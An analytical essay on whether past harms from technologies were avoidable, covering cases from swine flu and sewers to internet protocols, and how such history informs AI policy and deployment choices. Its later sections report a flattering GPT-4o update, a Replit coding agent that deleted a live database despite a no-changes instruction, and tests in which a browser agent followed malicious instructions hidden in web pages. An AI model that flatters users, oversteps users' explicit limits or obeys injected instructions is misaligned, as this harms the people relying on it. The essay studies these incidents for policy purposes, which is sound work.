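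Mazur counts 13 false alarms and Hansen and Tickner count four, partly because their standards differ. In 1959 the American government warned that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Mazur counts this as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved.

Mazur also found that warnings were right more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The effort put into publicising a warning made no difference to whether it proved right. These patterns come from only 31 cases, all prominent enough to become national controversies. A typical warning in a scientific journal or a company's files may be right much less than 58% of the time.

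#### Swine flu in 1976

Hindsight can also make a reasonable precaution look foolish. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because it seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. The pandemic never came, and the press treated the programme as a fiasco.

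Hansen and Tickner count it as a false positive but doubt that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew. A comparison of costs supports that doubt. The milder of the two previous pandemics, in 1968, had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. This calculation leaves out side effects, which nobody had yet seen.

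A stronger criticism doesn't depend on knowing that the pandemic never arrived. The government's advisory committee never properly discussed one member's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The committee might still have rejected the idea, because officials feared that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. But storing the vaccine was an option in March 1976, and it would have avoided the injuries.

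### Assessing old technologies as if they were new

In 1972 Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies. It was unclear whether anyone could predict such effects, so the National Science Foundation paid researchers to study past technologies. In these studies, called retrospective technology assessments, researchers ask whether someone analyzing a technology when it was new could have foreseen its effects.

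The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues collected predictions about the telephone made between 1876 and 1940. This design was sensible because it used dated forecasts and included the bad ones. William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, thought Britain had little need of telephones because it had plenty of messenger boys. Alexander Graham Bell did much better, describing to investors in 1878 a network of wires that would connect homes and businesses through a central office.

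Pool found that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with a good understanding of who would pay for the service. But Bell's forecast was also a business plan, and it was accurate partly because his company had the power to build what he had described. Effects on society as a whole were harder to predict. The telephone helped companies crowd into skyscrapers and helped people move out to the suburbs, so even an analyst who foresaw both effects could not easily have said what the telephone would do to cities.

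These studies had their own selection problem. Researchers assessed the telephone, the transatlantic telegraph cable and city sewers, all of which people adopted widely. An analyst in 1876 would not have known which inventions were worth studying, and so would also have had to study many that went nowhere.

The work on sewers, led by the historian Joel Tarr, is the most relevant to avoidable harm. In the nineteenth century, American cities piped water into homes, usually without building any way to remove it. In Chicago, daily water use rose from 33 gallons a person in 1856 to 144 in 1882. People connected flush toilets to cesspools meant for much less water, and the cesspools overflowed. Anyone who compared the water going in with the capacity of the cesspools could have predicted the overflows.

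Cities then built sewers that emptied into rivers, and typhoid spread in towns downstream that drank the water. This was harder to foresee, because many engineers believed that a flowing river cleaned itself, and bacteriologists did not show how wrong this was until around the 1890s. But the London doctor John Snow had already warned in 1849 that contaminated water spread cholera, and in 1854 he persuaded local officials to remove the handle from a suspect pump. As the European Environment Agency points out, most medical authorities of the time rejected his theory. The officials did not need to be sure that Snow was right, because removing one handle cost almost nothing. An engineer in the 1860s would have needed much more confidence in this widely rejected theory to justify the far greater cost of treating a whole city's sewage.

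## How history has been used in arguments about AI policy

Governments writing rules for AI must decide how much to spend guarding against dangers that nobody has yet proved, and many of their advisers turn to history. The clearest example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Newsom then asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern such models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the results in June 2025.

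### California's six cases

Bommasani and colleagues studied three cases at length and three more briefly, looking for critical junctures "when regulation could have had a counterfactual impact on key policy outcomes". They cite Tetlock and Belkin's book on counterfactuals for this approach. They used newspapers, journal articles and government documents from the time, along with later scholarship.

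| Case | What happened | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early internet | Designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its weaknesses persisted | Build in safety early, because the chance to act may not last |
| Tobacco | Companies disputed evidence that smoking kills | Make companies disclose what they know about risks |
| Energy | Oil companies predicted global warming but stressed uncertainty in public | Have outsiders check companies' claims, and take simulations seriously |
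| Pesticides | Regulators combined safety tests and fines with grants and emergency exemptions | Use rewards as well as penalties |
| Building codes | Detailed rules, down to the height of a stair, did not stop people building homes | Clear standards can coexist with a healthy industry |
| Seat belts | Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968 | A safety rule need not make a product less useful |

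Bommasani and colleagues ask the right question, but they seldom say which rule, adopted by whom, would have changed the outcome. They come closest with tobacco. From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry one mild warning, and companies fought off stronger ones, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that stronger warnings would have had a greater effect on smoking, but they don't estimate how much greater.

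The history of oil companies' climate research is a weak argument for outside assessment of AI developers. Some writers argue that outside assessment of the oil companies' research could have led to better climate policy, but they acknowledge that independent academics had reached similar findings. Outside assessment may be more useful for AI, because developers know things about their models that outsiders can't easily find out. In a 2024 index, major AI developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

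Seat belts are the best evidence that a harm was avoidable, because they worked, they were already on sale, and a law could require all carmakers to fit them at the same time. But belts only helped people who wore them, and in the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans did. A 1984 poll found that 65% opposed laws requiring their use.

The choice of cases is also a weakness. The cases covered at length all ended in serious harm, the brief ones are all successes, and none is a false alarm or a rule that did more harm than good. Some commenters on a draft asked for examples of failed policies. Without such cases, the selection can't show how often early regulation helps.

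Other commenters objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies, since many publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives, and that it isn't yet known whether the companies will keep their public promises. The case for disclosure holds even if the companies' motives are good, because honest managers can misjudge a risk that outsiders would have spotted.

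#### Which lessons became law

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law than the one he had vetoed. It requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees working on safety who report grave dangers.

California's SB 53 therefore reflects almost all of the lesson from tobacco, but only part of the lesson from energy. It requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. The lesson from the internet had even less effect, because developers must explain how they protect unreleased models from theft but don't have to meet a minimum security standard.

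The history probably did more to justify these rules than to inspire them. SB 1047 required published safety plans and incident reports and protected whistleblowers, months before anyone wrote the case studies. It also required audits, which the energy case supports and SB 53 leaves out.

### Was the internet's insecurity avoidable?

Computers on the internet exchange data using shared rules called protocols. In the 1970s, the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded the research that produced the basic pair, TCP/IP. Bommasani and colleagues argue that officials missed the chance to make these protocols secure and that the flaws then became locked in.

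Much of their evidence concerns a different problem. They cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes and warned that operating systems were hard to secure, but an operating system runs a single computer, whereas a protocol governs the traffic between computers. They also cite the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in November 1988 and that copied itself across the network.

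GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an inquiry for Congress, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers, mainly through two software flaws and weak passwords. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) adds that the worm exploited features that let computers on a local network trust one another. Encrypting the traffic would have stopped little of this, because an infected computer would have encrypted the worm and sent it on.

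The TCP/IP protocols had serious flaws of their own. At about the time of the worm, a paper by Steve Bellovin showed that they had no way to check where a message really came from, so an attacker could pose as a trusted computer and run commands on someone else's machine (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*).

The cost of the missed opportunity is also unclear. Bommasani and colleagues put it at "millions of dollars annually", but their next sentence gives consumer losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the larger figure doesn't measure the avoidable losses, because it covers cybercrime in general, including crimes that don't rely on flaws in TCP/IP, such as tricking someone into revealing a password.

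#### What the designers knew

Experts understood the danger to shared computers by 1970. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a Defense Department task force that met from 1967 to 1969 and concluded that existing technology could not protect secrets on a computer that people without security clearance could also use. In 1972 a second panel estimated that the lack of secure systems was costing $100 million a year.

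The danger from strangers on a worldwide network was harder to foresee. *Internet of Crime?* (2015) quotes the Washington Post, where David Clark, one of the internet's designers, later recalled that the designers knew about untrustworthy people but "thought we could exclude them". *SoK* (2016) points out that Clark's paper on the design philosophy of the protocols never uses the word "security". That fits a network whose first users were mostly researchers and which few people then expected the public to join.

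#### What they could have built

Researchers tried repeatedly to build secure operating systems. The Air Force turned away from one in 1969 because of its limitations. It then backed a more ambitious project but never fully funded it, partly because some senior officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. That project ended in 1976. These efforts produced real plans and prototypes, but none had yet been shown to meet ordinary customers' needs.

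Network encryption was more advanced in the early 1970s than many accounts suggest. The newsletter Keyed In quotes the historians Bradley Fidler and Quinn DuPont, who say histories of computer networks have tended to neglect cryptography. According to *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017), the company BBN developed an encryption device for such networks around 1973.

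Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP, had access to advanced cryptography in the mid-1970s through a National Security Agency project. Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* reports that he couldn't share the work with his colleagues because it was secret. Academics published practical public-key encryption in 1977, four years before the final TCP/IP specification. But Cerf had been working on TCP/IP for five years and wanted to get it "built and tested", according to The Herald's *Internet born with two big flaws, says founding “father” Cerf*.

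#### Who could have chosen it, and at what price

ARPA had an unusually good opportunity to require every computer on its network to prove its identity. On 1 January 1983 it disabled the network's old protocol, so every computer still on the network had to use TCP/IP. GAO reports that a network database listed only about 200 host computers in 1982. By early 1989 there were more than 60,000, and no organisation was in charge of the whole internet. An identity requirement would have been far easier to impose in 1983 than six years later.

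The NSA was a serious obstacle to encrypted communication protocols. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency sought control over the security of private communications from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, so a protocol that depended on it could not have spread freely abroad. A protocol that verified the sender without encrypting the message might have met less resistance.

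ARPA would also have taken a risk by delaying TCP/IP to add security, because a simpler and equally insecure network might have overtaken it. In the 1980s a rival called OSI had the support of European governments and large computer companies, but its designers tried to complete a full specification before anyone built it. The result was so complex that people struggled to make it work, while TCP/IP was already in use.

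ARPA could probably have reduced one kind of attack, address forgery, at moderate cost in 1983. Bommasani and colleagues don't show this, and their own claim is much larger. The 1983 case also has little to do with regulating companies, since one part of the government was paying for the network and another was restricting the remedy.

#### A better case from the web

The slow spread of encryption on the web is stronger evidence of avoidable harm. Without encryption, anyone on the route between a website and its visitor can read or change the data they exchange. Bucknall and colleagues explain that HTTPS, which encrypts this traffic, was ready by 2000, but half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default in 2017.

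To encrypt their sites, website owners had to buy a certificate and set up software that even experts found difficult, and they lost little by not doing so. This changed when the service Let's Encrypt began providing free certificates, browsers started warning visitors about insecure sites, and the US government required encryption on federal sites. None of these measures needed a new kind of cryptography, so people could probably have taken them several years earlier.

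Cerf has said that security "is retrofittable into the internet", as KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws* reports. The web is evidence for his claim, though adding security to it took nearly two decades. Other repairs have gone worse. A secure version of the system that looks up website addresses dates from 2005, but fewer than one in ten internet domains use it.

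### Waiting for evidence

Newsom said in his veto of SB 1047 that AI rules must rest on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use history to argue that such demands can be used to delay regulation. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies and their allies paid for biased research and insisted it was too early to act. Casper and colleagues call these tactics the "Deny and Delay Playbook".

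One paper quotes three calls for caution without naming the speakers, to show how similar they are. They come from a doctor discussing tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The quotes are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because someone who honestly doubted a danger would use the same words. The four disputes in the paper also all concern dangers that proved real, whereas the people who asked for more evidence against saccharin were right.

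Casper and colleagues make a better argument about where evidence comes from. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are harder to measure than others. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time.

They therefore want governments to start with rules that produce information, and list 15 goals for such rules. This avoids much of the dispute about how dangerous AI is, because a disclosure rule is far less burdensome than a ban and so needs less evidence to justify it. It still imposes some burden, and a regulator needs enough expert staff to use what companies disclose.

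Casper and colleagues criticized, among others, a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 others called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that are hard to reverse. They complained that five of the 17 had business interests that the article did not disclose. The article's website later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The two sides still agree on a good deal. The California study cites Casper and colleagues when it recommends policies that generate evidence, and the 2024 article applied its high standard to drastic measures, not to disclosure requirements.

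### The nuclear analogy

Many proposals for international control of AI borrow from the history of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. These works cover the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country.

Critics say the two technologies are too different for the analogy to help. AI is software with thousands of ordinary uses, private companies lead its development, and inspectors can't detect it as they can uranium. Hatz replies that even without close similarity, people can use the analogy to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals seem less outlandish.

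The warnings are the most useful of these for judging present decisions. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the reviewed studies, Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that preserved one country's lead might fail for the same reason. But this is a single case, and nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted a fairer plan.

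Another study in the review draws on Soviet spying during the wartime bomb project. If AI secrets leak as easily as the bomb project's did, the leading developer can't count on a long lead in which to solve safety problems just before building a very powerful system. This lesson depends on spies being able to copy ideas, and software is at least as easy to copy as bomb designs were.

The Baruch Plan also shows that serious people can consider radical ideas in a crisis. That is a reason to discuss such ideas for AI, but it is not evidence that governments would adopt them or that they would work. Hatz's sample probably makes the analogy look stronger than it is, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Her sample of 43 would therefore leave out anyone who looked into the comparison and gave up on it.

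### People who draw the opposite lesson

Lipner presents the history of computer security as a warning to people who want to mandate security. After its own projects failed, the Defense Department wrote detailed security criteria, known as the Orange Book, and evaluated commercial products against them. The process was slow and costly for vendors, and the National Academies reported in 1991 that IBM was reluctant to aim for the higher levels. Government and industry eventually abandoned most of the scheme. Officials had seen the danger early and spent heavily on it, but still chose a remedy that few customers wanted.

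Nuclear power is the usual example of excessive caution. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. This is good evidence that a precaution can kill people, because they compared what happened with an estimate of how the same power system would have run without the closures. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of new safety rules for reactors that stay open.

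The investor Marc Andreessen claimed in 2023 that people have panicked about every important new technology, including electric light, cars and radio. His firm invests in AI, though that doesn't make him wrong. He chose examples that fit his claim, a flaw shared by lists of ignored warnings. Cars are also a poor example of unfounded panic, since they now kill more than a million people a year.

Others use history to argue about whether anyone can steer AI. Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Senator Richard Blumenthal compared AI to the Gold Rush and predicted that developers would not pause. Leach thinks such talk of inevitability, which the Mechanize essay takes further, discourages lawmakers from trying to slow AI down. But she doesn't test whether a pause was feasible, and Blumenthal's prediction could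 have been right for purely political reasons.

In *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historian Xiaochang Li argues, by contrast, that it was not inevitable that AI would learn patterns from huge amounts of data. In the 1970s most researchers tried to give computers explicit rules about language. IBM succeeded with statistics partly because it had about 100 million words of digitised text, much of it typed up for an antitrust case. The lawsuit may well have made the method succeed sooner. Whether it changed the eventual result is less clear, because digital text became plentiful within a few decades and other companies would then have had the same opportunity.

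### When a finding about one technology applies to another

A finding about lead or seat belts applies to AI only if what caused the past result is also at work now. Four comparisons matter most, and the results for AI are mixed.

#### The same mechanism

Internet security was hard to repair because new computers had to work with older ones. The protocols that AI agents use to connect to other software have the same problem. The most popular, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dates from November 2024. Bucknall and colleagues report that one of its early methods for controlling access was hard to set up safely. In one study, 96.6% of the servers tested had a flaw in this method. MCP's developers introduced a replacement in November 2025 but kept the old method as a fallback, so that existing software would still work.

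The internet lesson therefore applies quite directly to these protocols, but less well to the models themselves, because a company can replace a model without waiting for the rest of the world to change. The slow adoption of website security is also a poor guide to the problem of malicious instructions. The remedy for insecure websites was known for years before most people used it, but nobody yet has a reliable way to stop agents from following malicious instructions.

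#### Similar incentives

A cigarette company could not remove the danger without giving up most of its product. Making an AI model safer often makes it a better product, because customers don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. AI companies are therefore more likely to make voluntary improvements than tobacco companies were. This incentive disappears when the harm falls on people other than the customer, as with lead in the air, so the older cases are a better guide to harms of that kind.

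The internet's designers had public funding and no product to sell, but still put off security to get the network running. AI companies have investors and competitors, so they have more reason to hurry.

#### A comparable number of decision-makers

General Motors controlled leaded petrol in the United States through its patents, and ARPA could change the protocol of its whole network. AI has more decision-makers than either of those cases but far fewer than the web, where millions of site owners each had to adopt encryption. Bucknall and colleagues note that two people hold ultimate authority over MCP, and that eight companies appoint nearly all the board members of the foundation that looks after it. A safer design is easier to introduce when so few people have to be persuaded, but users have little say if those people choose badly.

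The number of developers an AI rule must reach depends on which models it covers. A handful of companies build the most capable models, but developers in several countries release models that anyone can download. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that governments can enforce building codes and pesticide rules within their own borders more easily than rules about computing. A state that acts alone on AI should therefore expect to prevent a smaller share of the harm than these cases suggest.

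#### Similar speed and reversibility

About 15 months after MCP's launch, researchers had identified over 70,000 possible servers for it. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. If regulators need two years to study a danger and use of the product doubles every year, four times as many people will depend on it by the time they finish. If use doubles every three months, 256 times as many will. Rapid adoption strengthens the case for studying AI products before release. It also weakens the analogy with seat belts, because lawmakers could argue about those for nearly a decade and still do a lot of good.

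Fast adoption matters less if people can undo it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or change it for every user within hours, whereas petrol companies couldn't remove the lead already in the soil. Early mistakes with such models should be easier to correct than in most of the historical cases, if somebody notices them. But once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for a downloadable model than for the same model on a company's own computers.

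## Which AI deployment choices can be shown to matter now

A deployment choice is a decision about how, to whom and under what conditions to release a technology, rather than whether to invent it. Anyone making such a choice about AI today faces a problem that Collingridge (1980) described in *The social control of technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects on society. By the time they can see those effects, the technology is often too embedded to change easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to a technology as it spreads, and that groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct efforts to control it.

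This dilemma is a useful warning, but it exaggerates both difficulties. Chemists warned General Motors about lead before leaded petrol went on sale, and governments eventually phased the fuel out. Decision-makers usually have some knowledge early on, and they can still make changes later, although it is harder.

Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and more on choices that people can correct later. How far to follow this advice depends on how inaccurate predictions are.

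### How well people predict the effect of a change

Researchers can measure how predictable an experiment's results were by collecting forecasts before the forecasters see them. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 53 four-week programmes of reminders and small rewards on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after they ended. Impartial judges failed to predict which would work best. Part of the difficulty was that each programme had only about 1,000 participants, as *Megastudy scepticism* points out, so chance probably affected the ranking.

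The judges' other mistake is harder to excuse. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared forecasts with results in five studies, including this one. In four of them, the averages were:

| What experts predicted | Average forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week from a programme | 2.5 | About 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
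| Percentage-point gain in trials by two American "nudge units" | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a published psychology result would replicate | 54% | 32% |

The gym forecast is so far off that some people may have misread the question, perhaps by giving total visits instead of extra ones. But the experts were too optimistic in every row, and in the first three, a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate.

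In the remaining study, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid people in various ways to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, then asked academic economists to predict the scores. The average forecasts ranked the incentives well but overestimated psychological effects. Paying people two weeks late cut their scores by 25 points out of about 2,000, whereas the forecasters expected a fall of 71.

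Predicting no effect is a good way to avoid large errors, but it doesn't help in choosing between two safeguards. Forecasts have some value for that choice. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated effects, but the average forecast was a fairly good guide to which effects would be larger. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other academics, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

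*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) found that some ways of combining forecasts beat guessing at picking the better of two policies. It also gives an example of forecasts that were badly wrong. Researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many people contacted the owner. Economists expected 69% to do so for an empty wallet and 66% for one holding about $94. The real figures were 39% and 66%, so the money made people much more likely to contact the owner.

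A reasonable lesson for AI is to trust experts' rankings of safeguards more than their estimates of how much each would achieve. In the vaccination and nudge-unit studies, forecasts were two to three times the actual effects. By that standard, a safeguard that experts expect to prevent 30% of a harm might prevent 10% to 15%. This discount is rough, because sending a text message is very different from redesigning a chatbot.

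#### Forecasting what would have happened otherwise

Judging a past decision also requires forecasting what would have happened if people had chosen differently. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called FOCUS to find better ways of making such forecasts. In its tests, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations. The agency's early description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, acknowledged that there was little evidence that organisations usually draw the right lessons from their mistakes. The agency's later summary says FOCUS improved analysts' work but gives no accuracy figures, so the claim is hard to assess.

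In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used a similar approach to test AI models' predictions about a computer strategy game. They saved a game partway through, changed one thing, such as a country's form of government, and let the game continue. They could then score predictions about the changed game in the same way as predictions about the original.

They have tried only two such changes so far, so their results on ordinary forecasts are more informative. They scored yes-or-no forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong), and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Nine models averaged 0.205 when predicting 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, which is slightly worse than always answering "50%". Newer models may do better, but these forecasts were about a game with fixed rules, and society is harder to predict.

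### Questions to ask about a present choice

The conditions for calling a past harm avoidable suggest five questions about a decision that someone still has to make. Each made a difference in at least one of the historical cases:

| Question | Why it mattered before |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | General Motors held the patents on leaded petrol, so it could have kept it off the American market |
| Would competitors undo the choice? | Other companies followed Purdue into the wider market for opioids |
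| Is an alternative ready? | Sun Oil was already selling petrol that resisted knock without lead |
| Can people reverse it? | Withdrawing thalidomide ended new injuries within months, but lead stays in the soil |
| Will anyone learn whether it worked? | In 1926 experts asked Congress to fund more research on lead, and it never did |

The first three help to estimate how much harm a safer choice would prevent:

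expected harm averted = harm if the danger is real × chance that it is real × chance that someone makes the safer choice × chance that the choice lasts × share of the harm it prevents

The last term should already account for any harm done by whatever people use instead. Someone who controls the decision can set the probability that it is made at 100%, but a campaigner or adviser can't.

Suppose a hypothetical flaw in chatbots would cause 10,000 serious injuries over ten years, if the danger is real. An adviser might give these estimates for a proposed safeguard:

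| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| The company adopts the safeguard | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| The safeguard stays in place | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of the harm it prevents | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **Expected injuries averted** | **32** | **288** | **2,592** |

No single estimate varies by more than a factor of four, but the highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of 81. That range overstates the uncertainty, because all four estimates are unlikely to be too high at once. If the errors are independent, a range of about 90 to 900 is as likely to contain the true total as each original range was to contain its own true value. But the errors may not be independent. Fierce competition, for example, makes a company less likely to adopt a safeguard and to keep it.

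The adviser can sometimes make a decision even with such a wide range. If the safeguard costs as much as 50 injuries would, it is worth adopting whether it prevents 90 injuries or 900. If it costs as much as 400 injuries would, the adviser should look for a cheap test first. An experiment showing that the safeguard prevents 20% of the harm would narrow the range to roughly 120 to 710 injuries.

Reversibility and learning don't appear in the formula, but they affect how serious a mistake is. A company can drop a safeguard after six months if it can tell that the safeguard is pointless.

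### Flattering chatbots and teenage users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but users in trials liked it and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it released the update.

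One company controlled this decision, the previous version was ready to use, and the reversal took only days. It is a good example of a choice the company could easily have made differently, since testing for flattery would have taken little effort. But it doesn't show how much harm the update did or how much the older version flattered people.

Competition is the main obstacle to reducing flattery further. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering answers made participants surer that they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to resolve it. Participants also rated the flattering answers better and trusted the model more. A company that makes its chatbot more honest may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

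Users can also get attached to a model quickly. When OpenAI replaced the 15-month-old GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, which suggests that Collingridge's problem of late control can arise within about a year.

The dispute over minors is more serious. Several families have sued chatbot companies after teenagers killed themselves. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations from 25 November 2025. The decision shows that a company whose main product is a companion can stop offering it to minors, although by then Character.AI was facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators.

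It is much less clear how much harm the ban prevents. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it more each day were lonelier at the end and depended on it more, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. The trial also included no children. Evidence about social media is no substitute, because a chatbot replies to one person in private, while much of social media's harm seems to come from comparing oneself with others.

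Teenagers can also switch to another chatbot. A state law avoids part of this problem by binding every company that operates in the state. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The rule costs little and is easy to reverse, but it relies on reminders, and experts tend to overestimate the effects of such measures.

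Researchers could learn more from Character.AI's ban by comparing 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who kept it, before and after the change. They would need to know users' real ages and ask the younger group what they did with the time instead.

### Model weights that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and modify it. A developer can decide on its own whether to publish them, but it cannot undo publication.

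When a developer releases a downloadable model, the relevant harm is what it adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing downloadable models. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger one to be as good as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own service, and only slightly better at biology than existing downloadable models.

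Comparing a new model with the best one already available is the right way to judge a single release, and it was a much more direct test than an analogy with nuclear secrets. But if every company uses this comparison, small increases in danger can add up. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the best one already available, downloadable models could be about 63% more dangerous after ten releases. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, but only if the leading developers in several countries accepted it.

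Developers can also publish a safer model instead of none. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted 10,000 rounds of retraining on the missing material and did as well as before on unrelated tests. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question. The method looks promising, but these models were small by 2026 standards, and it may not work as well on the most capable ones.

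Learning from mistakes is hardest with open release, because nobody can check private copies for misuse the way a company can check a model it runs itself. Open release also lets outside researchers study the models and small firms use them cheaply. These benefits are large, and a count of misuse would leave them out.

### What agents may do without asking

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as changing files or buying things. Its developer has to decide which actions it may take by default and which need the user's approval.

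In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a business's live database, although the owner had told it to make no changes. Within days, Replit began separating live databases from test ones by default. Programmers had already kept the two apart for decades. The harm was therefore about as avoidable as any in AI so far, though it was small.

Researchers can test many of these protections directly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported tests of an agent that used a web browser. The company hid malicious instructions in web pages and emails, and without new safeguards the agent followed them 23.6% of the time. With the safeguards, which included asking the user before risky actions, the figure fell to 11.2%. In those tests, the safeguards stopped just over half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Real attackers would adapt, so the safeguards could stop a smaller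 share in practice.

A default also prevents harm only while people leave it on. Anthropic reported in 2026 that new users let its coding agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. If requiring approval prevents 80% of accidents and users turn it off in 40% of sessions, it prevents at most 48% overall, assuming accidents are equally common in every session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have replaced one kind of supervision with another.

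People who approve dozens of requests an hour from an AI agent may stop reading them. It may be better to run the agent in a closed-off part of the computer, where it can do little damage. When Anthropic's staff did this in 2025, approval requests fell by 84%. A safer default that also saves time is more likely to survive competition, because customers have no reason to turn it off.

Default permissions for AI agents are probably the easiest of these choices to study. Companies can record what agents do, give different users different defaults at random, and change the defaults quickly. The evidence is weaker for actions that harm outsiders, who may never learn that an agent was responsible.

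### Holding a model back

A company can delay a model, or release it to only a few users at first. In 2019 OpenAI waited nine months before publishing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Two computer science graduates trained a similar model and published it before the nine months were up. Training a leading model now costs far more, so graduates would take longer to match one, but well-funded rivals can still release a similar model before a delay ends.

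Delaying a release only postpones harm unless people use the time to prevent it. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations instead of the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. This could prevent harm permanently only to the extent that people install the fixes in time.

Governments can impose delays too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

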